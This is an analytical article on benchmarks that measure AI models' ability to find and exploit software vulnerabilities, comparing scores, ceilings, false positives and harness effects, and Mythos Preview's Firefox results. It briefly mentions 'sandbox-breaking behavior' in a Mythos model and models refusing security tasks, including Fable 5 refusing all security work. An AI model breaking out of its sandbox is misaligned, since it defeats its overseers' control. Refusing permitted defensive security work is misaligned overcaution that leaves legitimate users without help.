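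Wang and colleagues also tested whether models that score higher on CyberGym find more new flaws. They ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on the latest versions of 431 projects, without giving them any vulnerability descriptions. GPT-5 found 22 previously unknown flaws and GPT-4.1 found 7. GPT-5 also scored higher on the benchmark, where GPT-4.1 solved about 9% of the tasks. The researchers took this as a sign that CyberGym is a reliable proxy for real-world ability, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence for that.

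### What CyberGym leaves out

Without the description, GPT-4.1 triggered the target flaw in only 3.5% of the tasks. CyberGym also covers only flaws that a sanitizer can detect, mostly memory errors in C and C++ programs. It could not include the missing check on the invoice page, because a page that shows a customer someone else's invoice does not crash.

An agent loses only time on wrong guesses, so it can keep submitting inputs until one works, whereas a security team would have to triage every false report. In the 2025 runs, 759 inputs earned no credit because they also crashed the patched version, but the researchers used them to find nine previously unknown flaws and 18 incomplete fixes.

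The original CyberGym test does not cover repairs or exploits. A follow-up, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), covers discovery, proof of concept and repair across 920 vulnerabilities.

### From 22% to saturation

Claude Opus 4.6 reached 74% on CyberGym early in 2026. By June, GPT-5.5 had scored 81.8%, Claude Mythos 5 83.8%, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work, 85.6%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. LLM Stats, a site that collects developers' own figures, lists 83.1% for Mythos Preview. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, so a score of about 82% has a standard error of one percentage point, and the 1.3-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview could easily be due to chance.

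Models probably had much less room to improve than the 15 points these scores leave. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, and suggests that subtracting these still overstates the room for improvement. The instructions did not make clear that only the described flaw counted. Anthropic had reported that leading models crashed the program in at least 95% of tasks when any crash counted, so most of the remaining failures were probably crashes caused by a different flaw.

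depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, from a security company, describes other false failures, such as descriptions that did not match the patch. The company concluded that the difference between 90% and 95% may mostly reflect tuning to the benchmark. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it reported five tests of security skills, and CyberGym was not one of them.

### Percentages and odds near a ceiling

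Suppose no model can solve 5% of a test's tasks as written, so the highest possible score is 95%. A model that scores 88% misses 7 points' worth of solvable tasks, and a successor that scores 92% misses 3 points' worth. The score rises by only 4 points, but failures on solvable tasks drop by more than half. If the highest possible score is really 93%, the same rise cuts those failures from 5 points to 1. The size of the improvement therefore depends heavily on the highest possible score, which testers can usually only estimate.

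Odds, the ratio of successes to failures, show such gains better than percentages. A rise from 50% to 55% takes the odds from 1 to 1.2, while a rise from 90% to 95% takes them from 9 to 19. Both are gains of 5 points, but the second halves the number of failures. Epoch AI's general index uses a curve on which a given gain in capability multiplies the odds by the same factor wherever the model starts. XBOW reports some of its results as odds.

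Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery test covers 1,829 published vulnerabilities. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them and Opus 5.5 found 81.3%. The article describes this as a relative increase of 10.2%. Mythos 5.2 also missed 44% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 5.5, and its odds of finding one were twice as high (8.6 versus 4.3).

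Mythos 5.1 had scored 78.3%, according to Newsbricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade*, so the odds of success were 2.4 times as high for Mythos 5.2. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that Mythos 5.2 had "roughly doubled" the discovery metrics of Mythos 5.1 on Firefox. He did not say what those metrics were, and the match with the odds may be a coincidence. Still, anyone looking only at the 11-point rise would probably have expected a smaller change.

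Odds become unstable when few failures remain. On a test of 100 tasks, going from two failures to one doubles the odds, and a single lucky run can do that. Impossible tasks also distort the odds. In the example with the 95% ceiling, the rise from 88% to 92% multiplies the raw odds by 1.6, but the odds on solvable tasks by 2.4.

### Epoch AI's cyber index

In June 2026 Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, including CyberGym, into a cyber version of its index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the two models is quite uncertain.

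Epoch AI found two reasons why some people had concluded that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good. Many of the benchmarks in the first comparisons were close to saturation, and some testers had used an early internal version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. A team that relies on published scores should therefore check which version of a model the testers ran.

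A 7-month lead on this index is weak evidence about discovery, because most of its benchmarks measure exploit development. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code. The closest was a private Anthropic test, based on OSS-Fuzz, that also rewards exploits. On that test, Mythos 5 caused at least a crash in 80% of tasks, Mythos Preview in 76.7% and Opus 4.8 in 61.5%. To assess discovery, Epoch AI had to rely mainly on reports from companies that used the model, which left the size of the gain unclear.

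### Harder tests of exploit development

The table lists CyberGym and the harder tests, with a leading score on each.

| Test | Tasks | What the model must do | Leading score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CyberGym | 1,507 | Trigger a described flaw | 85.6% (GPT-5.5-Cyber) |
| ExploitBench | 41 | Exploit a known flaw in a browser engine | 100% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| ExploitGym | 898 | Exploit a known flaw in a wider range of software | 42.4% (GPT-6 Astra) |
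| SEC-bench Pro | 344 | Trigger a particular flaw in a browser engine or the Linux kernel | 85.4% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| SWE-Test | 60 | Construct an input that reaches a chosen point in a program | 55.0% (Qwen3.8-Max) |
| FrontierCyber | 226 | Find and exploit unknown flaws in current products | 38% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| CatastropheBench | 19 | Find and exploit unknown flaws in major internet software | 0% (GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5) |

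ExploitBench uses old flaws in Chrome's V8 engine and gives the model both the vulnerable version and the fix, so it has nothing to discover. The test divides progress towards full control into 16 capabilities, which a program checks one by one, so a partly successful model still gets some credit. Mythos Preview led the test in May 2026, but GPT-6 Astra had saturated it by September. (According to Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, the hints that Mythos Preview received in some runs were automatic messages about its budget of turns, not help from people.)

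OpenAI was concerned that models might have seen the old flaws in training, so it built a fresh version from 20 V8 flaws from June to August 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on this version and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, compared with 100% and 78.5% on the original. The lower scores don't prove that the models had memorised the old flaws, because the fresh version requires full control, which some of its flaws may not allow. OpenAI also found that the limit of 300 turns had held Sol back. Sol scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits, which is still less than a third of Astra's score.

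In ExploitGym, the model receives a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it, and must write an attack that runs the model's own code on the target. The paper *ExploitGym* reports 157 working exploits for Mythos Preview, 120 for GPT-5.5 and 15 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5's 120 exploits amount to 13% of the tasks, but it scored 26% in figures OpenAI published in June. The setup evidently made a large difference, and the models in the paper had only two hours per task.

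More recently, thezvi's blog post *Fable and Mythos 5.2* cited a score of 39% (341 out of 869) for Mythos 5.2 from Anthropic's system card. GPT-6 Astra scored slightly higher, at 42.4%, but OpenAI ran that test without a time limit. ExploitGym's developers told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of the flaws allow a full exploit. If the ceiling is 65%, Astra has already solved about two thirds of the solvable tasks.

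Most customers cannot use these abilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and Mythos is available only to approved organisations. If someone asks Fable 5.2 for an exploit, a filter blocks the request and Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, so a Mythos score on ExploitGym does not indicate what a Fable user would get. OpenAI also ran its exploit tests without the public product's safeguards.

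Exploit scores can also understate a model's value for defence. Anthropic wrote that Opus 5 had improved at finding vulnerabilities but was "substantially behind" Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

### Tests closer to discovery

SEC-bench Pro draws on the Linux kernel, V8 and Firefox's JavaScript engine, which each have millions of lines of code. Each task still concerns one flaw and comes with instructions for triggering it, so the test falls between reproduction and an open search. Lee and colleagues replaced CyberGym's crash rule with a model that judges whether the input triggered the right flaw. The judge had a precision of 99.1% and a recall of 97.2%.

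On SEC-bench Pro, GPT-5.5 solved 58% of the tasks, while GLM-5, an open-weight model, solved 13 of 344, or 4%. On CyberGym, the slightly newer GLM-5.1 was only 13 points behind GPT-5.5. The difference between the two GLM versions may explain some of the smaller gap, but probably not most of it. The open model looked like a reasonable substitute for GPT-5.5 only on CyberGym. SEC-bench Pro may not separate leading models for much longer, though, since GPT-5.6 Sol has reached 79.1% and GPT-6 Astra 85.4%.

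In SWE-Test's main tasks, a model must produce an input that reaches a chosen point in a program. The test does not use lists of known flaws, and nobody has published the answers, so a model cannot have memorised them. Shi and colleagues also let five models search 11 programs for up to 12 hours each and confirmed 13 distinct bugs, not all of them security flaws. The table compares the two results, counting a bug once for each model that found it.

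| Model | Pass rate on the main tasks, with feedback | Confirmed bugs in the open search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-Max (preview version in the search) | 55.0% | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35.0% | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 35.0% | 2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 30.0% | 0 |

The models with higher pass rates also found more bugs. This comparison covers only five models and a handful of bugs, but few benchmarks offer one at all. The harness had a very large effect here. Qwen3.7-Max passed 30% of the tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and none in another harness called Terminus 2. All the models tested are Chinese, so the results don't help a team choose between Claude and GPT.

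FrontierCyber comes closest to real attacks. Irregular gives the model a current product with its normal defences and a goal to reach, but does not say where to look. The product has no planted flaw, and may have none that the model can use. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of the 197 challenges then in the test. The model found new flaws in a widely used database system and in several current phones.

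GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe of these flaws, and its cost per success was similar or slightly lower. On Irregular's easier Atomic Challenges, both models solved all 22 medium and hard tasks at least once. FrontierCyber and the saturated test both suggest that Sol was only a small improvement, but FrontierCyber is better evidence because it had plenty of room for a higher score. The later step to GPT-6 Astra was much larger. However, FrontierCyber does not measure discovery separately, because a model that finds a flaw but cannot exploit it gets no credit for reaching the goal.

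### Tests that every model fails

ZeroPath's *Introducing CatastropheBench* (2026) describes a test in which an AI agent has to find a new flaw in a piece of software and use it to run a program on the target. The agent gets the source code but no internet access. Seven of the targets, including Firefox and the web server nginx, are versions with no known flaw of the required kind. Twelve more are releases from 2010 and 2015, which ZeroPath expected to be easier. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 each failed all 19 of their runs, although Opus 5 refused to take part in 10. ZeroPath also set up two deliberately vulnerable programs to confirm that its grader could register a success.

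A zero on this test hides small gains just as a saturated score does. A model with a 0.1% chance of success per run would fail all 19 runs 98% of the time, and a model with a 1% chance would still fail them all 83% of the time. At 95% confidence, 19 failures rule out only success rates above about 15%. For Opus 5, the nine runs it did not refuse rule out only rates above about 28%.

The test also gives no partial credit for discovery, so a model could find a new flaw in nginx and still score zero. ZeroPath designed it to warn of catastrophic ability, and it may work well for that, but it does not help a team decide which of two models would find more flaws in its code.

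Scores of zero also give little warning of a sudden jump. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the network had no planted route for an attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

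Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error had given the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Success rates on the test had gone from the bottom of the scale to the top in a single step, so they could no longer separate the two Astra models. But the median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

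## Two tests on vulnerabilities the models could not look up

In June 2026, Epoch AI looked for an unsaturated benchmark of vulnerability discovery but found none. Several tests meant to fill that gap have appeared since. Vercel and depthfirst, which both make AI tools that find security flaws, released benchmarks with secret tasks in July and August. In October, Galea Curmi and Wilde reported how 24 combinations of model and harness performed on a production system whose flaws nobody had published. All three tests measure discovery, but their results differ on whether more capable models produce more false positives.

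### From 150 files to 265 flaws

Galea Curmi and Wilde's target, which they call Conduit, is a gateway that passes requests from applications to language models run by various providers. Its code is public, so it may have been in the models' training data, but there was no CVE record or published fix for them to learn from. The scanner is DeepSec, an open-source program from Vercel. Both researchers work at Georgian, which made neither the scanner nor any of the models.

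DeepSec first searches the code for suspicious patterns and picks out files to investigate, about 150 in Conduit. An agent then reads those files in batches and reports any flaws it finds. Finally, the same model rereads the code in a new session and keeps only the reports it still classifies as real flaws.

The researchers added three checks of their own. They grouped reports that described the same root cause in different words, had a model from a different family review each new finding, and required a proof of concept that worked on an isolated copy. Each configuration ran twice. The 48 runs found 265 distinct security flaws and 511 ordinary bugs. One flaw let a caller redirect Conduit's outgoing requests, with the login credentials attached, to a server of the caller's choice.

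The table shows the average of two runs for half of the configurations.

| Model | Confirmed flaws per run | False-report rate | Cost per confirmed flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.3 | 121.0 | 15.0% | $0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105.5 | 10.6% | $0.11 |
| Qwen 3.8 (27B) | 96.0 | 8.8% | $0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.0 | 5.9% | $0.87 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 93.5 | 16.8% | $0.05 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.5 | 6.5% | $1.25 |
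| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5 | 15.8% | $1.34 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0423 | 69.0 | 26.3% | $1.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.0 | 20.3% | $1.01 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 50.0 | 5.5% | $0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.5 | 12.0% | $1.17 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 21.0 | 20.8% | $0.01 |

Price was a poor guide to results. GLM-5.3-Flash found more flaws than Opus 5 at about a twenty-fifth of the cost per flaw. These costs mix real bills with estimates from list prices, and leave out the researchers' own checks. The ranking compares models together with their harnesses. The Claude models ran in Anthropic's harness, the GPT models in OpenAI's Codex, and most of the others in the minimal mini-SWE-agent, so Opus 5 might have done better or worse in another harness.

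Newer versions did not always find more flaws. Opus 4.8 found fewer than Opus 4.6, but its two runs found 35 and 64, so the difference could be chance. The newer DeepSeek V4 Pro found 19 fewer flaws than the older one but also made far fewer false reports.

Part of that low false-report rate comes from strict self-checking. Galea Curmi and Wilde reviewed the reports that 12 of the models had rejected. On average, the models had discarded about 10% of the real flaws and bugs they had found. GPT-5.6 Sol discarded less than 2%, but the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro discarded 23%. A team using DeepSeek V4 Pro could probably recover some flaws just by changing the instructions for the self-check.

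### A second run or a second model

GLM-5.3's two runs together found 160 of the 265 flaws, or 60.4%, more than any other configuration. Its true recall must be lower, because the 265 include only flaws that at least one run found. Later parts of the study confirmed another 65 flaws and bugs that none of the 48 runs was credited with finding.

Thirty-eight of the flaws (14.3%) were each found by only one model. Galea Curmi and Wilde take this as evidence that the models complement each other and that good coverage requires a combination. They are probably right, but the 14.3% is weaker evidence than it looks. If every model has a 2% chance of finding a hard flaw in any run, the flaw has a 62% chance of being found at least once in 48 runs. In about 60% of those cases, only one model will have found it, even though every model was equally likely to.

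Adding a second model is better than running the first one again if it finds more new flaws for the same money. An average run of GLM-5.3 found 121 flaws, and a second run added 39. A run of GLM-5.3 cost about $105 and a run of GPT-5.6 Luna about $12, so adding Luna may well be the better choice.

Nohl, in *Beyond Fable*, found even less overlap. Nohl works at Allurity, a security group whose services include code reviews. Four models reviewed a finance application, and three of them also reviewed a voting application. Between them they reported 53 categories of flaw, but only two categories appeared in all four models' results. These figures exaggerate the differences, because one model did not review the voting application and the counts include unconfirmed reports.

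### Separating the prompt from the context

Galea Curmi and Wilde also tested how much the harness matters by changing what DeepSec showed four of the models during the investigation. The minimal prompt was a few lines asking for security vulnerabilities. The engineered prompt contained an instruction to think like an attacker, a severity scale, a list of about 27 kinds of flaw and advice on avoiding false positives. A third version added a map of the program's structure to the engineered prompt. The map, produced by the static analyser CodeQL, showed which functions call each other, where outside input enters and which sensitive operations that input might reach.

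The study's main result is the change in total score from the first version to the third, with each flaw weighted by severity from 5 points (critical) to 2 (low). The total rose by 86% for the small model Gemma-4-31B, 36% for GLM-5.1, 20% for Composer-2.5 and only 2% for GPT-5.5. This suggests that weaker models need the help and the strongest hardly benefit.

But the third version differs from the first in two ways, and the raw counts of confirmed flaws show that these changes had very different effects.

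| Model | Minimal prompt | Engineered prompt | Engineered prompt and program structure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |

The engineered prompt helped all four models. Adding the map helped Gemma, but the other three found fewer flaws with it. GPT-5.5 still gained the least from the prompt (8%), but the model that gained the most, GLM-5.1 (134%), was not the weakest.

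The drop for GLM-5.1 does not prove that the map did harm. The figures for the engineered prompt come from the main comparison of 24 configurations, where GLM-5.1 cost $70.80 per run, compared with $24.10 with the map. Composer-2.5 cost $19.90 with the engineered prompt and $5.10 with the map. If cost reflects how long the agents worked, both models may have found less with the map partly because they did less work. GPT-5.5 cost nearly the same either way, and its drop of 6.5 flaws is within the normal variation between runs.

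Each average covers only two runs per prompt version, and some combine very different results. With the full prompt instead of the minimal one, GLM-5.1's count fell from 36 to 29 in the first run but rose from 25 to 55 in the second. The gains for Gemma and Composer are more believable because both models improved in both runs.

The effect on false reports differed by model. GPT-5.5's false-report rate fell from 10.0% with the minimal prompt to 6.5% with the engineered prompt and 5.3% with the map. GLM-5.1's rose from 13.3% to 28.4%, then to 29.4%. For the other two models, the engineered prompt lowered the rate, but with the map it was about the same as with the minimal prompt. Composer-2.5's rates were 18.4%, 11.2% and 18.3%, and Gemma's were 32.3%, 20.8% and 32.9%.

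In another version, the researchers gave the models a tool to look up parts of the map as needed. GPT-5.5 used it in every batch of files, while Gemma, the weaker model, used it in only 3 of 32 batches in each run.

To see whether the results held for other software, the researchers tried the map on 21 CyberGym tasks in C and C++, without giving the models descriptions of the flaws. Each of the four models found one or two more of the known flaws with the map than without it. This difference is very small, and the researchers also pointed the models to the right file, which removed most of the navigation.

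### Does a stronger model need less help?

XBOW credited much of GPT-5's success to its own platform without testing the platform separately. Two academic groups have kept the model the same and changed only its instructions or harness. Neither found that weaker models always benefit more.

In *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing* (Wang, Ng and colleagues, 2026), an agent wrote its own audit instructions. It started with none, audited projects with known flaws, compared its reports with the answers and revised the instructions after its failures. The final test used 371 serious flaws disclosed between January and April 2026. GPT-5.4 found 6 of them without the instructions and 23 with them. GLM-5.1, in a different harness, found 36 without instructions and 42 with them. When the researchers gave GLM-5.1's instructions, with minor adaptations, to the much smaller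 Qwen3.6-27B, it found 24 flaws instead of 9.

GPT-5.4 had the largest relative gain because it had done so badly without instructions, though it was not the weakest of these models in general. The instructions changed both where it looked and how it judged its findings. The share of its reports that the grader accepted as serious flaws rose from 11% to 27%. In roughly 2–7% of cases, however, an agent found the target flaw without the instructions and missed it with them. Wang and colleagues think the instructions sometimes directed attention away from simple flaws.

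In *MetaVul*, Ceka, Garg and colleagues (2026) had an agent repeatedly rewrite a harness after reading about its earlier mistakes on 202 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. They then tested the resulting harnesses on 430 pairs from PrimeVul. A harness developed with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the share of pairs that the newer Opus 5 got right by 14.7 percentage points. Three smaller models, each using a harness developed with another model, gained 4.7 to 8.4 points.

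Much of this improvement came from the model flagging fewer functions. With GPT-4o, the best transferred harness raised the number of correct pairs from 74 to 103 out of 435. The model flagged 33% of the repaired functions, down from 54%, but only 43% of the vulnerable ones, down from 58%. The gap between the two rates grew from 4 points to 10, so the model did get better at telling the versions apart, but a team using this harness would miss more flaws than before. PrimeVul's functions come without the surrounding program, so the effect on a full audit could be quite different.

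### How dfbench works

depthfirst's *Introducing dfbench v1* (2026) describes a benchmark of 253 private examples containing 910 vulnerabilities. depthfirst sells a product that finds and repairs flaws in code, and its own model, dfs-large1, is one of those in the results. All models ran in the company's internal harness unless it stated otherwise.

The examples are much closer to a real audit than most public tests are. The median repository has 2,169 files, and an example contains 3.6 known flaws on average, so an agent that stops after finding one will score badly. About 15% of the flaws require information from more than one repository. In one example, an attacker can crash a management program without logging in. The first repository exposes a public address, the second allows updates through it, and the third contains an update function that calls itself until the program runs out of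 memory for the calls.

Unlike Conduit's flaws, these had all been disclosed before the test. depthfirst turned off network access, removed each project's later history and kept the examples private, so an agent could not look the flaws up. A model could still have memorised a flaw in training, so the company dropped any example in which an agent cited a CVE number or named the flaw without opening the faulty file. This filter removes the obvious cases of memorisation, but it would miss a model that had memorised a flaw and read the file anyway.

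dfbench has three tasks. Detection measures recall, and validation measures precision on 27 of the examples. The third, differential analysis, gives the agent a list of known flaws and a later version of the code. The agent has to decide which flaws remain and which have been fixed, and find any new ones.

### Estimating precision without a complete list

If an agent reports a flaw that is not on the list, either the agent is wrong or the list is incomplete. To reduce this ambiguity, depthfirst counts only reports about files in which somebody has already found and fixed a flaw. The project must have at least 10,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity, and the file must have gone nine months with no changes and no new flaws reported. The company argues that a known flaw attracts other researchers to the same file, so if they find no others, the file probably has none. It therefore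 counts any other flaw an agent reports in that file as a false positive.

depthfirst supports this with data on 11,965 past flaws, 425 of which were followed by the disclosure of another flaw that had been in the same file all along. Let π be the share of such files that contain a second flaw, and S the share in which nobody has reported one yet. Files without a second flaw all stay quiet, so they make up (1 − π) / S of the quiet files. The risk that a quiet file still hides a flaw is therefore

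risk = 1 − (1 − π) / S

S can be estimated from the records, but π cannot, because nobody knows how many flaws remain undiscovered. depthfirst assumed that π was 10%, which puts the risk for the most popular projects at about 2% after 500 days and implies that about 8% of the files had a second flaw reported by then. If π is 20%, the same records give a risk of 13%. The risk falls over time whatever π is, so depthfirst says its value doesn't matter, but the precision scores depend on how much risk is left.

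An error of this size would matter only moderately. Suppose a model makes 40 reports about the files in the 27 examples, and 20 match known flaws, for a precision of 50%. If 13% of the files contain another flaw, that is three or four files. Counting three more reports as correct would raise the model's precision to 57.5%, which could change the order of two similar models but wouldn't make a poor result good.

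The assumption also creates a bias that matters more for new models. If a stronger model finds a flaw in a file where earlier searchers found nothing, the benchmark will count it as a mistake, so the best models could look less precise than they are.

depthfirst's safeguard is human review. Its researchers examined every unexpected finding in the first few agent runs and traced whether an attacker could really use it. Correcting the list changed the measured precision by less than 5%, and further rounds turned up no more real flaws. This is better evidence than the statistical argument. It comes from the company's own staff, however, and a much stronger model would need a fresh review.

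### Stronger models reported more

On dfbench, recall and precision moved in opposite directions. depthfirst explains that the more powerful models reported more, which gave them more chances to find the known flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol kept writing down possible findings and returning to uncertain parts of the code. Gemini 3.6 Flash tended to stop after one or two ideas, so it had higher precision. The announcement charts recall and cost for 20 models but gives no precision figures, so it is hard to tell how large the trade-off is.

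Many of the false positives looked plausible. In one case, an agent found that a web framework kept one page cache per process, and that two applications shared a process in one test. It concluded that one application could serve the other's private pages, but never checked whether this crossed a real security boundary. Other reports described attacks that needed unlikely conditions or did almost no damage.

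At higher reasoning settings, models were worse at one part of the differential task, recognising that a flaw had been fixed. They kept reasoning about the old flaw until they concluded that something was still wrong. A team that rescans its code after every repair would keep getting reports of flaws it had already fixed.

AWS's Deception Benchmark shows a similar trade-off across models. When the prompt asked for proof, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly flagged safe code least often but missed the most flaws. Claude Opus 5 had the fourth-fewest false positives and missed far fewer flaws than any of those three, so the trade-off is smaller for some models than for others.

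### DeepsecBench found the reverse

*DeepsecBench* (Ubl and Dodds, 2026) tested models on 50 files from an undisclosed open-source project, using a list of 231 flaws that people had judged to be real. The results are medians of three runs. Vercel makes DeepSec and sells access to many of the tested models through its AI Gateway.

| Model and reasoning setting | Recall | Precision | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
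| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 30.7% | 96.3% | $55.98 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum | 28.1% | 88.0% | $127.93 |
| Claude Opus 5, medium | 24.7% | 70.5% | $31.96 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 21.2% | 94.3% | $17.95 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 17.7% | 95.5% | $43.42 |
| Kimi K3, high | 14.7% | 77.1% | $12.38 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, medium | 9.5% | 80.0% | $10.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum | 5.6% | 81.3% | $7.56 |
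| Claude Haiku 4.5, default | 3.9% | 33.3% | $5.91 |

Here the models with the highest recall mostly had high precision as well, and more reasoning improved both measures for Sol and Opus 5. (Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable model on general release, is missing because it refused to do security work.)

One possible reason for the disagreement with dfbench is that the two benchmarks grade findings that are not on the list differently. dfbench treats them as false by default, whereas DeepsecBench uses another model to judge them. That model may accept the same plausible mistakes that depthfirst's reviewers rejected. But a lenient judge cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Galea Curmi and Wilde required working proofs and still found a false-report rate of only 5.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

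The tests also use different standards for what counts as a real flaw. A proof of concept shows that an attack works, but not that anyone would fix the flaw. Galea Curmi and Wilde acknowledge that Conduit's maintainers might accept some of their 265 flaws as known risks, or already block them with protections outside the code. depthfirst's reviewers rejected findings with little practical impact, so a model that reports many minor flaws would do worse on dfbench. The harness probably matters too, since DeepSec's instructions warn against common false positives and its self-check removes some of the rest.

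Vercel's overall score is of little use to a team that is short of time for triage, and the published recall and precision columns are much more informative. The score combines precision P and recall R as 5PR / (4P + R), which gives recall more weight. At the low recall seen here, precision hardly affects the result. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 35.6 with 96.3% precision, and would still score about 33 if its precision were 50%.

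The gain from the same upgrade can also differ greatly between tests. Moving from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 raised recall on DeepsecBench fivefold at the maximum setting, from 5.6% to 28.1%, but raised the number of confirmed flaws in Conduit by only 55%. Moving from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol raised recall on DeepsecBench by 73% but the count in Conduit by only 10%, a difference smaller than the gap between Sol's own two runs. The newer model did better on both tests each time, but neither test reliably predicts how many more flaws a team would find in its own code.

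## Claude Mythos Preview in Firefox and curl

In spring 2026, two open-source projects had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, search their code, with very different results. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the model had found in Firefox. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program, received five reports and confirmed one. Neither case shows what share of the existing vulnerabilities the model found, but both are closer to a security team's situation than any benchmark is, because the people who judged the reports also had to fix the flaws.

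### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The exploits it wrote got much of the attention, but Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) also claimed in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, and had already found thousands of serious ones. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the vulnerabilities, so Anthropic could publish details of very few.

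The harness was simple. Anthropic put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The agent read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. Anthropic had each agent focus on a different file, starting with those the model had ranked most likely to contain flaws. A final agent judged whether each reported flaw was real and important. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings.

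The best-controlled evidence comes from a test in which Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects, and graded the crashes on a five-level severity scale. Opus 4.6 reached the lowest level 150 to 175 times and the next level about 100 times. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at those two levels, between two and four times as many, depending on whether the first figure for Opus 4.6 includes the second. Anthropic sells both models, but it gave them the same targets and the same number of runs.

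### 22 flaws, then 271

Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in January, of which Mozilla rated 14 high severity, 7 moderate and 1 low, according to The Hacker News (2026). The 14 were equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox flaws Mozilla fixed in 2025, according to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

Three months later, Firefox 150 fixed the 271 flaws Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* lists 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. The share rated high was 66%, compared with 64% for Opus 4.6, so Mythos Preview's larger total did not come from counting more trivial flaws.

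A high-rated flaw may not let an attacker take over the browser, though. Mozilla gives the rating to flaws with certain symptoms, such as the program using memory after releasing it, and assumes that somebody could exploit them with enough effort. It generally doesn't build exploits to check. An attacker would also have to combine most high-rated flaws with others, because Firefox runs web pages inside a sandbox that limits the damage.

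One of the flaws had been in the code for 20 years. Another appeared only if a web page contained a table with more than 65,535 rows, which overflowed a 16-bit number. The automated tools that test Firefox with random inputs had missed it for years. But The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reported that Mozilla had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found.

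### Mozilla's pipeline

Mozilla had previously asked language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to read high-risk code and report flaws. The trials showed some promise but produced too many false positives for large-scale use. Valentine had the same complaint about ZeroPath's scanner in 2025.

The problem became manageable once an agent could test whether the bugs it suspected were real. After fixing the flaws Anthropic had sent in February, Mozilla built a harness on top of the machines and software it already used for random-input testing. Engineers, helped by automated signals, choose a file or function. The harness tells the agent that this code contains a bug and asks it to find the bug and build a test case. The agent then runs the test case and can drop the suspected bug if nothing goes wrong in Firefox, so a speculative report now uses some computing time instead of hours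 of an engineer's time.

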